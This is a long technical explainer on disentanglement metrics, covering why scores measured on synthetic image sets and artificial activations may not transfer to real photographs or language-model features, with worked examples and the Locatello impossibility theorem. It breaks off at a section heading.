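# Whether interpretability measured on synthetic data transfers to real data, and why the true factors are seldom known

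## How is a representation scored against known factors?

A machine-learning model turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes everything else from that list. Interpretability researchers want to know whether people can make sense of these numbers, for example whether one stands for an object's colour and another for its position. The most direct test compares the numbers with the properties that generated the data, which requires a record of those properties. Synthetic data has such a record because somebody wrote the program that made it, but photographs, speech and text almost never do. Researchers have therefore developed many of their methods, and many of the scores they use to judge methods, on synthetic data, and it is uncertain how far the results hold for real data. The problem first arose in work on images, mostly from 2017 to 2024, and returned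 in 2025 and 2026 in work on the internal workings of language models.

### Factors and latents

A factor of variation is a property that differs between examples and helps to generate them, such as an object's colour or position. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual assumption that data, whether natural or synthetic, are generated in two steps. First a value is drawn for every factor, $v \sim p(v)$, and then an observation is drawn given those values, $x \sim p(x \mid v)$. For example, five numbers may generate a picture of 4,096 pixels. The recorded values of $v$ are the ground truth.

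A data set can have more than one complete list of factors. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives the example of a set of rectangles, where length and width describe every rectangle completely, but so do width and diagonal. The paper assumes that someone has chosen the list beforehand, and every score in common use rests on the same assumption. For synthetic data, the obvious list is the set of parameters in the program that drew the pictures, but real data may have no obvious list.

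Each coordinate of a representation is a latent. A representation is disentangled if each latent follows only one factor, so for the rectangles one latent would be an invertible function of length and another of width. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, adopt this definition from earlier work by Bengio, Courville and Vincent and call it "clearly a simplistic one". It does not allow for correlated or hierarchical factors, and they thought it suited synthetic data better than most realistic data, so the field's definition of success was itself biased towards synthetic data.

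Most of the image methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the latents $z$, normally a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each latent, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of $z$. Training minimises, on average over the images,

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

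The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed prior $p(z)$, a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE, and $\beta > 1$ gives the beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. Kim and Mnih explain its effect by splitting the second term, averaged over the data, into the information that the latents carry about the image and the distance between the overall distribution of the latents and the prior. A larger $\beta$ pushes the latents towards independence, which helps disentanglement, but it also reduces the information they carry, which blurs the reconstructions. Two later variants, FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE, penalise only the statistical dependence among the latents. None of these losses uses factor labels, so a low loss does not prove that the latents match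 the factors, and the match has to be checked separately.

### The standard image sets

Four image sets recur throughout this literature.

| Data set | Images of | Factors (number of values) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | a white 2D shape on black | shape (3), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | one object in a room | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), viewing angle (15) | 480,000 |
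| Cars3D | computer models of cars | car type, elevation, azimuth | 17,568 |
| SmallNORB | toys | toy type (5), lighting (6), elevation (9), azimuth (18) | 48,600 |

Elevation is the camera's angle above the object, and azimuth is its angle around the object. The counts of factors vary a little from paper to paper. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021) lists six factors for dSprites because it includes colour, which is always white; the other five vary. The figures for Cars3D appear in *DisCont* (2020). According to *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024), SmallNORB shows 50 toys, ten of each type, and 50 × 6 × 9 × 18 gives the 48,600 images. *DAVA* (2023) lists the four SmallNORB factors in the table; counting the individual toy within its type makes five. Unlike the other datasets, SmallNORB consists of photographs of physical toys, but it belongs with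 them because the photographers controlled and recorded every setting.

Three properties make such sets convenient for measurement. Every factor is known, so the latents can be compared with the factors. The factors are also independent. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) states that in dSprites and Shapes3D each factor takes its values uniformly, regardless of the values of the others. Finally, every combination of values occurs, so the size of each of those two sets is the product of the number of values each factor can take, which for dSprites is 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32.

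Independence matters because a latent that follows one of several independent factors carries no information about the others. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, show what happens without it, using the example of fruit. Colour depends on the kind of fruit, so a latent that tracks the kind perfectly also carries information about colour, and its score drops even though the model has made no error. Full coverage matters because some scores require the evaluator to hold one factor fixed and vary all the others. Kim and Mnih concede that their score requires this, that it may be impossible when the data lack some combinations of factors, and that the score does not suit dependent factors. More generally, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, state that access to the true factors is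 seldom a fair assumption for real data, and that synthetic datasets are a reasonable baseline without it.

Even when the factors are known, the evaluator has to choose which ones to score. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) scored models on dSprites but left shape out of the list of factors and treated it as noise.

### Five scores

Researchers first judged disentanglement by eye, using a procedure called a latent traversal. They varied one latent at a time, decoded the result and looked at how the image changed. Kim and Mnih objected that this is slow and subjective, and that comparing algorithms reliably would take many traversals. Scores replace this visual judgment with a calculation, and five of them are standard.

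Higgins and colleagues proposed the **BetaVAE score** together with the beta-VAE. The evaluator picks a factor and draws a batch of image pairs, where the two images in each pair share that factor's value and differ at random in everything else. The evaluator then takes the absolute difference between the two representations in each pair, latent by latent, and averages these differences over the batch. The averages form one training example for a linear classifier that predicts which factor was fixed, and the classifier's accuracy is the score. If a latent follows only the fixed factor, its average difference is zero, which makes the factor easy to identify. However, the classifier can also succeed by elimination. Kim and Mnih describe a beta-VAE trained on dSprites that has latents for the two positions and for size but none for rotation. It still scores 100% (with shape left out of the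 scoring), because the classifier can infer that rotation was fixed when none of those three latents stays constant.

**FactorVAE score.** Kim and Mnih proposed this score to fix the flaw in the previous metric. The evaluator again fixes one factor, but now divides each latent by its standard deviation over the whole data set and notes which latent varies least within the batch. A majority vote then assigns each latent to a factor, and the score is the accuracy of that assignment. The classifier can no longer identify a factor by elimination, because some latent has to vary least when that factor is fixed. But the score does not depend on how much less that latent varies than the others. Sepliarskaia and colleagues obtained a perfect score of 1 with three latents that each blend three factors almost evenly, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

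**MIG.** Chen and colleagues wanted a measure without a classifier and its settings. They used mutual information $I(z_j; v_k)$, the amount by which knowledge of latent $z_j$ reduces uncertainty about factor $v_k$. For each factor the evaluator finds the latent with the most information about it, $z_{j^{(k)}}$, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, the total uncertainty there was to remove. The mutual information gap is the average over the $K$ factors:

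$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j; v_k)\Big).$$

The mutual information gap lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for using the gap between the top two values rather than the top value alone. The gap shrinks if the latents are a rotated mixture of the factors, because several latents then carry information about each factor. It also shrinks if a second latent duplicates the first.

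The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score, from Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan's *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), uses the same kind of gap but replaces mutual information with how well one latent predicts the factor. It fits a straight line for a continuous factor and uses thresholds for a categorical one. Because the fit is linear, SAP can give a perfectly disentangled code a low score. When Sepliarskaia and colleagues set each latent equal to the fifteenth power of its own factor, SAP was 0.32.

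**DCI.** Eastwood and Williams proposed a set of three measures in 2018, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The first of them is what people usually mean by the DCI score. For each factor the evaluator trains a predictor that sees all the latents at once, and reads off how important each latent was to it. For latent $j$, let $p_{ij}$ be the share of its importance that goes to factor $i$, out of $M$ factors. The latent's score is

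$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{ij}\log_M p_{ij},$$

which is 1 if the latent serves a single factor and 0 if it serves all of them equally. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more important latents. Small leaks can add up in this formula. In an example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues with eleven factors, each latent devotes 80% of its importance to one factor and 2% to each of the other ten, and the score is only 0.6.

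### A two-bit example

A small example shows what these numbers do and do not measure. The data are four equally likely images of an object that is red or blue and small or large. We write colour and size as bits (red and small are 0, blue and large are 1), and each factor has an entropy of one bit. We can then compare three codes, each with two latents.

| First latent; second latent | Information about colour, in bits | Information about size, in bits | MIG |
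|---|---|---|---|
| colour; size | 1; 0 | 0; 1 | 1 |
| colour; whether colour equals size | 1; 0 | 0; 0 | 0.5 |
| number of the image, 1 to 4; constant | 1; 0 | 1; 0 | 1 |

The first code is perfectly disentangled. For colour the gap is 1 − 0, for size likewise, and the average is 1.

In the second code, the latent "whether colour equals size" is 1 for small red and large blue objects and 0 for the other two. Half of the small objects are red and half are blue, so this latent alone gives no information about size. Neither does the colour latent. The gap for size is therefore 0 − 0, and the MIG is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The code still contains all the information, since size can be worked out from the two latents together, but size is harder to read because it no longer has its own latent. The two latents are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, just like colour and size, so the frequencies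 of the images give no reason to prefer the first code. Locatello and colleagues prove a far more general theorem to this effect.

The BetaVAE score is 100% for both of these codes, so it does not distinguish them. In the second code, the first latent never differs within a pair when colour is fixed, while both latents differ in about half of the pairs when size is fixed. A linear classifier can therefore identify the fixed factor without error.

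The third code puts everything into one latent that numbers the images. This code is entangled in the ordinary sense, but its MIG is 1 because that latent determines both factors and no other latent carries information about them. Its DCI score is 0 because the latent is equally useful for predicting both factors. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that on simple data a large $\beta$ can gather all the factors into one latent and make MIG large, and its experiments had to exclude such models.

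### Where the scores disagree

The third code points to a difference in what the scores measure. Locatello and colleagues call a representation disentangled in the strict sense if each latent captures only one factor, and compact if each factor sits in only one latent. DCI measures strict disentanglement, while MIG and SAP measure compactness and do not fall when one latent carries several factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested whether each of the five scores is always high when its target property holds and always low when it fails. Only MIG passed both tests, but its target property was compactness, which the third code has.

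Compactness may not be desirable. An angle is awkward to store in one number because 359 degrees and 0 degrees are neighbours on the circle but far apart on the scale. Storing the angle's sine and cosine avoids the jump but requires a second latent. When Carbonneau and colleagues scored a code that stores four angles this way, the DCI score based on a random forest was 1.0 and MIG was 0.0.

Scores disagree less on trained models, though the disagreement grows beyond the simplest data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models with six methods on eight data sets. The five standard scores correlated strongly with one another on dSprites and two variants of it, but only mildly on the other sets. They also show two Shapes3D models whose traversals look about equally good. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, and the other has a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI score of 0.94, so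 the two scores rank the models in opposite order. Carbonneau and colleagues imitated a practitioner tuning a beta-VAE by trying 36 settings on Cars3D and again on SmallNORB, then ranked the results by each of many scores. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ran in opposite directions.

Kumar and colleagues had to choose between two scores that disagreed on dSprites. Their own method had a BetaVAE score of 98.7 and a SAP of 0.19, while a beta-VAE with $\beta = 60$ had 95.7 and 0.55. They looked at the traversals, found that the beta-VAE separated the factors better (though its images were hazy blobs), and concluded that SAP was the better score. They may well be right, but their conclusion relies on the visual judgement that scores were meant to replace.

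Part of the disagreement comes from how the scores are estimated, not from the concepts behind them. Chen and colleagues computed MIG from samples of the encoder's distribution over the whole data set, while Locatello and colleagues used the encoder's mean, with 10,000 images and 20 bins per latent. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports MIG for both samples and means, and finds lower values for samples because they contain noise. Locatello and colleagues also found that scores are repeatable with 10,000 labelled examples, which a synthetic data set supplies automatically, but much less so with 100. A MIG of 0.4 in one paper and 0.5 in another may therefore be little evidence of which model is better, unless both papers used the same code on the same data.

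### Directions inside a language model

In language models the object of study is different. For each piece of text that a language model processes, every layer of the network holds a vector of numbers, its activation, often with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The single coordinates seldom have a clear meaning. Many researchers assume that concepts are directions in this space, an idea that goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. On this view an activation $a$ is a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$, one for each concept,

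$$a \approx b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset and the strength $c_i$ is zero for most concepts at any one moment. There can be many more features than coordinates if the directions are allowed to overlap a little. This crowding, known as superposition, is efficient for the network and makes its activations hard to read.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the crowding. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the standard form:

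$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes a long list of latents $f$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, each multiplied by its latent. Training minimises the squared error $\|a - \hat a\|^2$, usually plus a penalty on the number or size of the active latents; some versions instead keep only the $k$ largest. Researchers hope that the learned directions are the model's features. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stress, nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose directions they chose themselves. The parallel with images is close but incomplete, because the maker of dSprites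 knows that a list of factors exists, while the existence of a definite list of directions in a language model is part of the hypothesis.

### What might transfer

"Transfer" from synthetic to real data can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them need not bear on the others.

A claim that interpretability transfers can be about the representation learned by one particular network. To test such a claim, a researcher trains an encoder on rendered images, applies it unchanged to photographs, and checks whether the latent variable that tracked rotation in the rendered images still does.

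Transfer can also mean that the ranking of methods and settings carries over. Researchers retrain the encoder on the real data, so they only need method A to still beat method B, or $\beta = 4$ to still beat $\beta = 16$. Most readers take this kind of ranking from a benchmark table, but it can fail to transfer even between two controlled data sets. Locatello and colleagues chose settings by their score on one data set and compared them with randomly chosen settings. The chosen setting did at least as well in 81.9% of trials with a new random seed on the same data set, but in only 59.6% on a different data set, where chance would give about 50%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are more hopeful about sparse autoencoders, because several patterns already known from language models reappear on their artificial activations. Reproducing known patterns is weaker evidence than predicting an unknown ranking.

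Finally, transfer can concern whether a score stays valid, meaning that a higher score goes with a more interpretable representation on real data as it does on synthetic data. This matters most for proxy metrics, which are scores that need no ground truth, such as the reconstruction error. A researcher can calibrate a proxy metric on synthetic data by computing its rank correlation with MIG or DCI over many models. A correlation near 1 means that the two metrics rank the models in nearly the same order. The same calibration on real data would require the true factors, and researchers use a proxy because they don't have them.

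## Why do real datasets rarely come with their true factors?

A full test of disentanglement needs a label for every factor in every example, and some scores also need every combination of factors. Real datasets seldom meet these requirements, partly because of practical problems that more money and labour could sometimes solve. It is also unclear which factors to record.

### The cost of a complete set

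MPI3D gives an idea of the practical cost. It is a set of photographs of physical objects with every factor recorded, which *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced in order to compare simulated images with real ones. A robotic arm holds a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras at different heights, and a rotating table changes the colour of the background. The set contains every combination of six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three backgrounds and forty positions for each of the arm's two joints:

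$$6 \times 6 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 40 \times 40 = 1{,}036{,}800 \text{ images}.$$

(The paper's text mentions four shapes but then lists six, and the total requires six. Four would give 691,200.)

Each new factor multiplies the number of images needed. Five levels of lighting would have raised the total to 5,184,000, so the builders removed this factor by enclosing the platform in black sheets and lighting it evenly. They also had to ensure that every remaining factor was visible in the pictures. A cylinder that turns about its own axis looks the same at every angle, so no encoder could recover the angle from a photograph. The builders avoided this by arranging the arm so that an object's axes of symmetry never line up with the axes of the joints. Complete ground truth is therefore possible for photographs, but they achieved it with 72 objects in a closed box, where the factors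 are as independent as they are in dSprites.

*Transferring disentangled representations* (Dapueto, Noceti and Odone, 2024) used an easier method. It started from Coil-100, which has 7,200 photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, and rotated and rescaled each photograph by computer. This produced about 1.1 million images with four known, independent factors, but two of the four are synthetic.

### Real sets with some of the labels

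More often, a real data set records only some of its factors. RGB-D Objects, which Lai, Bo and colleagues describe in *A Large-Scale Hierarchical Multi-View RGB-D Object Dataset*, contains about 250,000 colour and depth images of 300 household objects in 51 categories. Each object made a full turn on a turntable while a camera filmed it from each of three heights. The labels cover the object's category, its pose (its angle on the turntable) and the camera's elevation. Dapueto and colleagues, who used part of the set, point out that the background and lighting also vary but are not labelled.

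A missing label can hide entanglement. Suppose one latent follows both pose and lighting, but lighting is not labelled. DCI divides a latent's importance among the labelled factors only, so all of it goes to pose, and the latent gets a perfect score of 1 even though it is entangled.

The labels that do exist are less reliable than the parameters of a program that generates synthetic data. The notes to the University of Washington's *RGB-D Object Dataset* describe its pose labels as approximate. Annotators marked the pose in two images of each video, and interpolation supplied the rest on the assumption that the turntable moved at a constant speed, which it did not always do. Lai and colleagues also had to choose a zero angle for each category, which for coffee mugs was the view with the handle on the right. An apple has no such landmark, so it is doubtful that "90 degrees" means the same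 thing for two different apples.

CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, has far more labels. According to *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which introduced the dataset, a professional labelling company marked forty yes-or-no attributes in each image, for a total of more than eight million labels. Forty such attributes allow $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, so the photographs cover at most one combination in five million. Many of the missing combinations, such as a bald person with bangs, are impossible.

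The attributes also differ in kind from factors of variation, which are usually assumed to produce the image. CelebA's attributes are judgements people made about existing images. Some concern things that did shape the picture, such as whether the person wore a hat. But "attractive" is an opinion about the result, and *Fairness GAN* (2018) explicitly treats it as the labeller's judgement. The same paper reports that the labellers were 50 paid participants aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, and a different group might well have judged differently. The forty attributes also omit lighting and head angle, both of which affect much of the image.

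In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) checked how reproducible such judgements are. They had two people label 1,000 of the images independently, and the two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed about eyeglasses in three images, all of which showed glasses pushed up onto the head. They disagreed about high cheekbones in 512 images, about as many as if they had tossed coins. The published labels are also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of pictures that showed the same face twice, and in 860 of them the two copies had opposite labels for "pointy nose". A more careful definition would settle the disagreement about eyeglasses, but it is harder to see what would settle the one about cheekbones, since nothing in the face marks the point at which they become high. A latent that measured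 cheekbone height perfectly could still score poorly against these labels.

In medicine, privacy is a further obstacle. *Automated detection of myopic maculopathy using five-category models* used 1,750 retinal photographs, taken with several types of camera from patients of different ages and both sexes. For privacy, the images came without personal information, so nobody could check whether a latent varied with age or sex. *Learning from small data* trained networks to classify a patient's sex from retinal photographs that came from clinical care and had no record of ethnicity.

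Liu, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain*, note that a complete list of factors for brain tumour scans would include the texture and location of the tumour, the shape of the brain, the scanning protocol and the contrast of the image, among other things. They conclude that it is not realistic to identify every factor and cover every combination. Some of these factors are also correlated. If a hospital uses only one kind of scanner, anything specific to its patients will be correlated with that scanner. More data from other hospitals could weaken this correlation, but some correlations would remain however much data was collected. In an example from Liu and colleagues, removing the heart also removes its atria and ventricles, so the presence of a heart and the presence of its parts cannot vary independently.

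### More than one right list

Even someone who could measure everything about a scene would have to choose how to describe it. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* gives the example of colour, which can be described by its amounts of red, green and blue, by its hue, saturation and brightness, or in several other equally valid systems. But an evaluator who scores against one of these systems penalises a model that has learned another.

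The penalty can be severe. Suppose a dot sits at one of the four corners of a square, each equally likely, and the evaluator records its horizontal and vertical coordinates, one bit each. A model learns the two diagonals instead. Its first latent is 0 at the bottom left, 2 at the top right and 1 at the other two corners, and its second latent does the same along the other diagonal. Together the latents identify the corner exactly. Alone, each latent determines both coordinates when its value is 0 or 2, which happens half of the time, and gives no information about either one otherwise, so it carries half a bit about each. Since the two latents are equally informative about each coordinate, both gaps are zero and the MIG is 0. If the evaluator had listed the diagonals as the true factors, a model with one horizontal and one vertical latent would have scored 0.

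*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) makes this dependence on a choice part of its definition. It starts with the changes a scene can undergo, and only then considers properties. In its main example, an object moves around a grid and changes colour in steps around a circle of hues. Movement doesn't affect colour and recolouring doesn't affect position, so the group of changes splits into subgroups for horizontal movement, vertical movement and colour. A representation is disentangled under a given split if it divides into parts that each respond to one subgroup and ignore the others. A part may have several coordinates, on any suitable axes, so the definition accepts both red-green-blue and hue. The same representation can therefore be disentangled under one split and entangled under another. For example, a representation that mixes horizontal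 and vertical position is disentangled if all movement counts as one subgroup, but entangled if the two directions count separately.

The definition rules out some natural-looking lists of factors, such as a solid object's rotations about each of three axes. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the reverse order. The rotations therefore do not split into independent subgroups, and no representation can disentangle them in this sense, even if the dataset includes all three angles.

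Higgins and colleagues assume that the structure of the world dictates a natural split, in which position and colour are separate, and they suggest that an agent could discover it by acting. Gravity, for example, makes vertical movement different from horizontal movement, which is a plausible reason to prefer the upright axes to the diagonals in the example of the dot. However, they leave finding the natural split to future work, and their assumption doesn't help to choose between colour systems, which are equally valid under their definition.

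The argument also applies to synthetic data. The parameters of the dSprites program are the "true" factors in the sense that a programmer used them. Another program that used diagonal axes could draw identical pictures, so synthetic data provide only a list of factors that everyone has agreed to use.

### The missing list for language models

People agree that objects in a photograph have positions and colours, but nobody knows how many features a language model has, or whether it has a definite list of them. In special cases, researchers know some of what to look for. For example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello might track the state of the board, but ordinary text has no equivalent. Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find the list of features by itself.

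Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature breaks down into simpler ones. They compared eight sparse autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small.

In one test of completeness, researchers inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A latent that lowered the error added information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that raised it mostly duplicated information already there. An autoencoder with 768 latents was incomplete, because 657 of the 1,536 latents in a larger one had no close match in it, including a latent for the phrase "make sure".

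A larger dictionary has a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, two of which are active for any one object. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own, such as "blue square", so that only one is active per object. Since training rewards having few active latents, it favours the nine combinations over the six simpler features. To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a smaller autoencoder on the directions learned by one with 49,152 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When they gave another language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original latent out of five, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

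These breakdowns are only partial, because the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts leave out some of the Einstein direction, so it may be more than a combination of them. Still, small dictionaries leave features out and large ones fuse them, so it is hard to see how any one size could be the right one.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical features exist and suggest that other methods should look for them. One could go further and conclude that a network has no single correct list of features, just as a colour has no single correct set of coordinates. Their caution seems right, since they studied one family of methods on two language models, and a method can fail to find a list that exists.

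A list of factors can be useful without being the only correct one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Higgins and colleagues make a similar point about images, noting that someone looking for a forest doesn't need to represent each tree. Likewise, a hospital that wants to detect tumours has good reason to separate a tumour's location from the scan's contrast, even if the image could be divided up in other ways.

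This is a good defence of interpretability as a practical aim, but it changes what the scores mean. On this view, a high MIG means that the latents match a list of factors that somebody chose for a purpose, so two researchers with different purposes could rank the same models in opposite orders without either being wrong. Language models have no agreed list to compute a MIG against, so researchers have to get their test from the task itself.

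## Can the true factors be recovered from the data alone?

Locatello and colleagues proved that a learning algorithm cannot recover unrecorded factors from the data alone without further assumptions, even when the factors are independent. It could do so if the model behind the data were identifiable, which means that enough data determine the factors completely, apart from harmless ambiguities such as their order and units. Any representation that fitted the data well enough would then be correct, and nobody would need labels to check it.

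### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers two or more continuous factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ that are independent, so that $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. There are then infinitely many invertible functions $f$, from the set of possible factor values to itself, for which

$$P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \ \text{ for all } u, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost all } u.$$

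The equation on the left means that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, so its coordinates are independent too. The inequality on the right means that a change in any one factor changes every coordinate of $f(z)$, so $z$ and $f(z)$ are completely entangled.

A program could draw an object from its position and size. A second program could take the numbers $f(z)$ as input, convert them back to position and size, and draw the same object. Any given picture would be equally common under both programs. An algorithm given only the pictures could not determine which program made them, no matter how many it had, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one program's inputs would be entangled with respect to the other's.

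Locatello and colleagues construct $f$ by converting the factors into Gaussians, rotating them and converting them back. Suppose position and size both vary uniformly between 0 and 1, and one picture has position 0.84 and size 0.50.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile. For uniform factors this changes nothing.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile. The picture's numbers become about 1 and 0.
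3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries, such as a rotation by 45 degrees. The numbers become 0.71 and −0.71.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1. The numbers become 0.76 and 0.24.

Only the rotation mixes the numbers, because the other steps treat each number separately. Any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees would also work, so there are infinitely many such functions.

The rotation goes unnoticed because two independent standard Gaussians look the same from every angle. Their joint density is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. The rotated latents are

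$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each rotated latent has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for Gaussians implies independence. A picture with $z = (2, 1)$ has $w = (2.12, -0.71)$, and the squared coordinates add up to 5 for both $z$ and $w$. If the object moves by one unit and keeps its size, $z$ becomes $(3, 1)$ and $w$ becomes $(2.83, -1.41)$, so both rotated latents change. Each has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with position and therefore carries $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-0.5) = 0.5$ bits about it. The same holds for size, so the MIG is 0, as it was for the diagonals in the dot example.

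Factors with other distributions must be converted to Gaussians before they are rotated. Uniform factors, for example, fill a square, and rotating it directly gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate limits the other. This dependence would reveal the rotation. The theorem does not cover discrete factors, but the two-bit example shows that they have the same problem. The code "colour; whether colour equals size" has independent coordinates, just like "colour; size".

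### The older result

Statisticians had known a version of this since the 1950s from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from their mixtures. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources can be recovered up to order and scale. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that this works because a sum of independent variables is generally closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations of the observations are the sources.

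This argument fails for nonlinear mixing. In 1952 Darmois took two observed quantities, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and replaced $x_2$ with its percentile among the cases with the same $x_1$. The percentile is uniformly distributed whatever $x_1$ is, so it is independent of $x_1$, and the two together still determine the data. Any observed variable could therefore count as an independent component, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. For images, that would include the brightness of a single pixel. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Locatello and colleagues describe their own contribution as an explicit construction in which every factor mixes with every other.

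The theorem applies to methods that would have to work for any generative model. Real data may have structure that an arbitrary generative model lacks, and a network may learn some solutions more easily than others, a preference called an inductive bias. A beta-VAE may therefore still find the factors of dSprites, but if it does, it must be because its bias happens to suit those images. The same bias could suit photographs less well, so success on synthetic data is weak evidence about real data unless we know what the bias is.

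### What 14,400 models showed

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well the biases of existing methods work. They trained 14,400 models, one for each combination of six VAE variants, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and eight data sets. (The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights.) The data sets were the four standard image sets, MPI3D, and three versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape.

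As the penalties grew, samples of the latents mostly became less correlated, as the methods' losses were designed to achieve. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and for several methods the means became more correlated. The scores also depended heavily on the random seed. According to the paper's table, the choice of method explained 43% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and regularisation strength together explained 64%, which leaves 36% to the seed. (The paper's text instead gives 37% and 59%. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version with seven data sets and six scores instead of seven, reported those figures.) The seed's share varied widely. For MIG, it was 71% on the noisy version of dSprites but only 11% on SmallNORB. On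 Cars3D, a lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

This would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried four quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the distance between the encoder's distribution and the prior, the overall training objective, and the statistical dependence among the latents. Some correlated with the disentanglement scores in some cases, but not consistently. Later methods select models by how well runs with different seeds agree.

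The remaining option is to choose the method and its regularisation strength on a labelled data set and reuse them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, Locatello and colleagues picked the combination that scored best with one seed, trained it with another seed, and compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen combination did at least as well as the random model.

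| Where the combination is reused | Judged by the same score | Judged by a different score |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| Different data set | 59.6% | 52.7% |

Ties count as successes, so a useless recipe would score slightly above 50%. A score of 52.7% therefore shows almost no benefit. The earlier version of the study gave similar figures, between 54.9% and 80.7%. Good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version, which are nearly the same data.

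The bottom row of this table applies to someone with unlabelled photographs. Their results would probably be worse than the figures suggest, because all eight data sets have a few independent factors. But Locatello and colleagues used a single network architecture and varied only one setting per method, so other architectures or settings might have given more reliable results.

### Why the methods work at all

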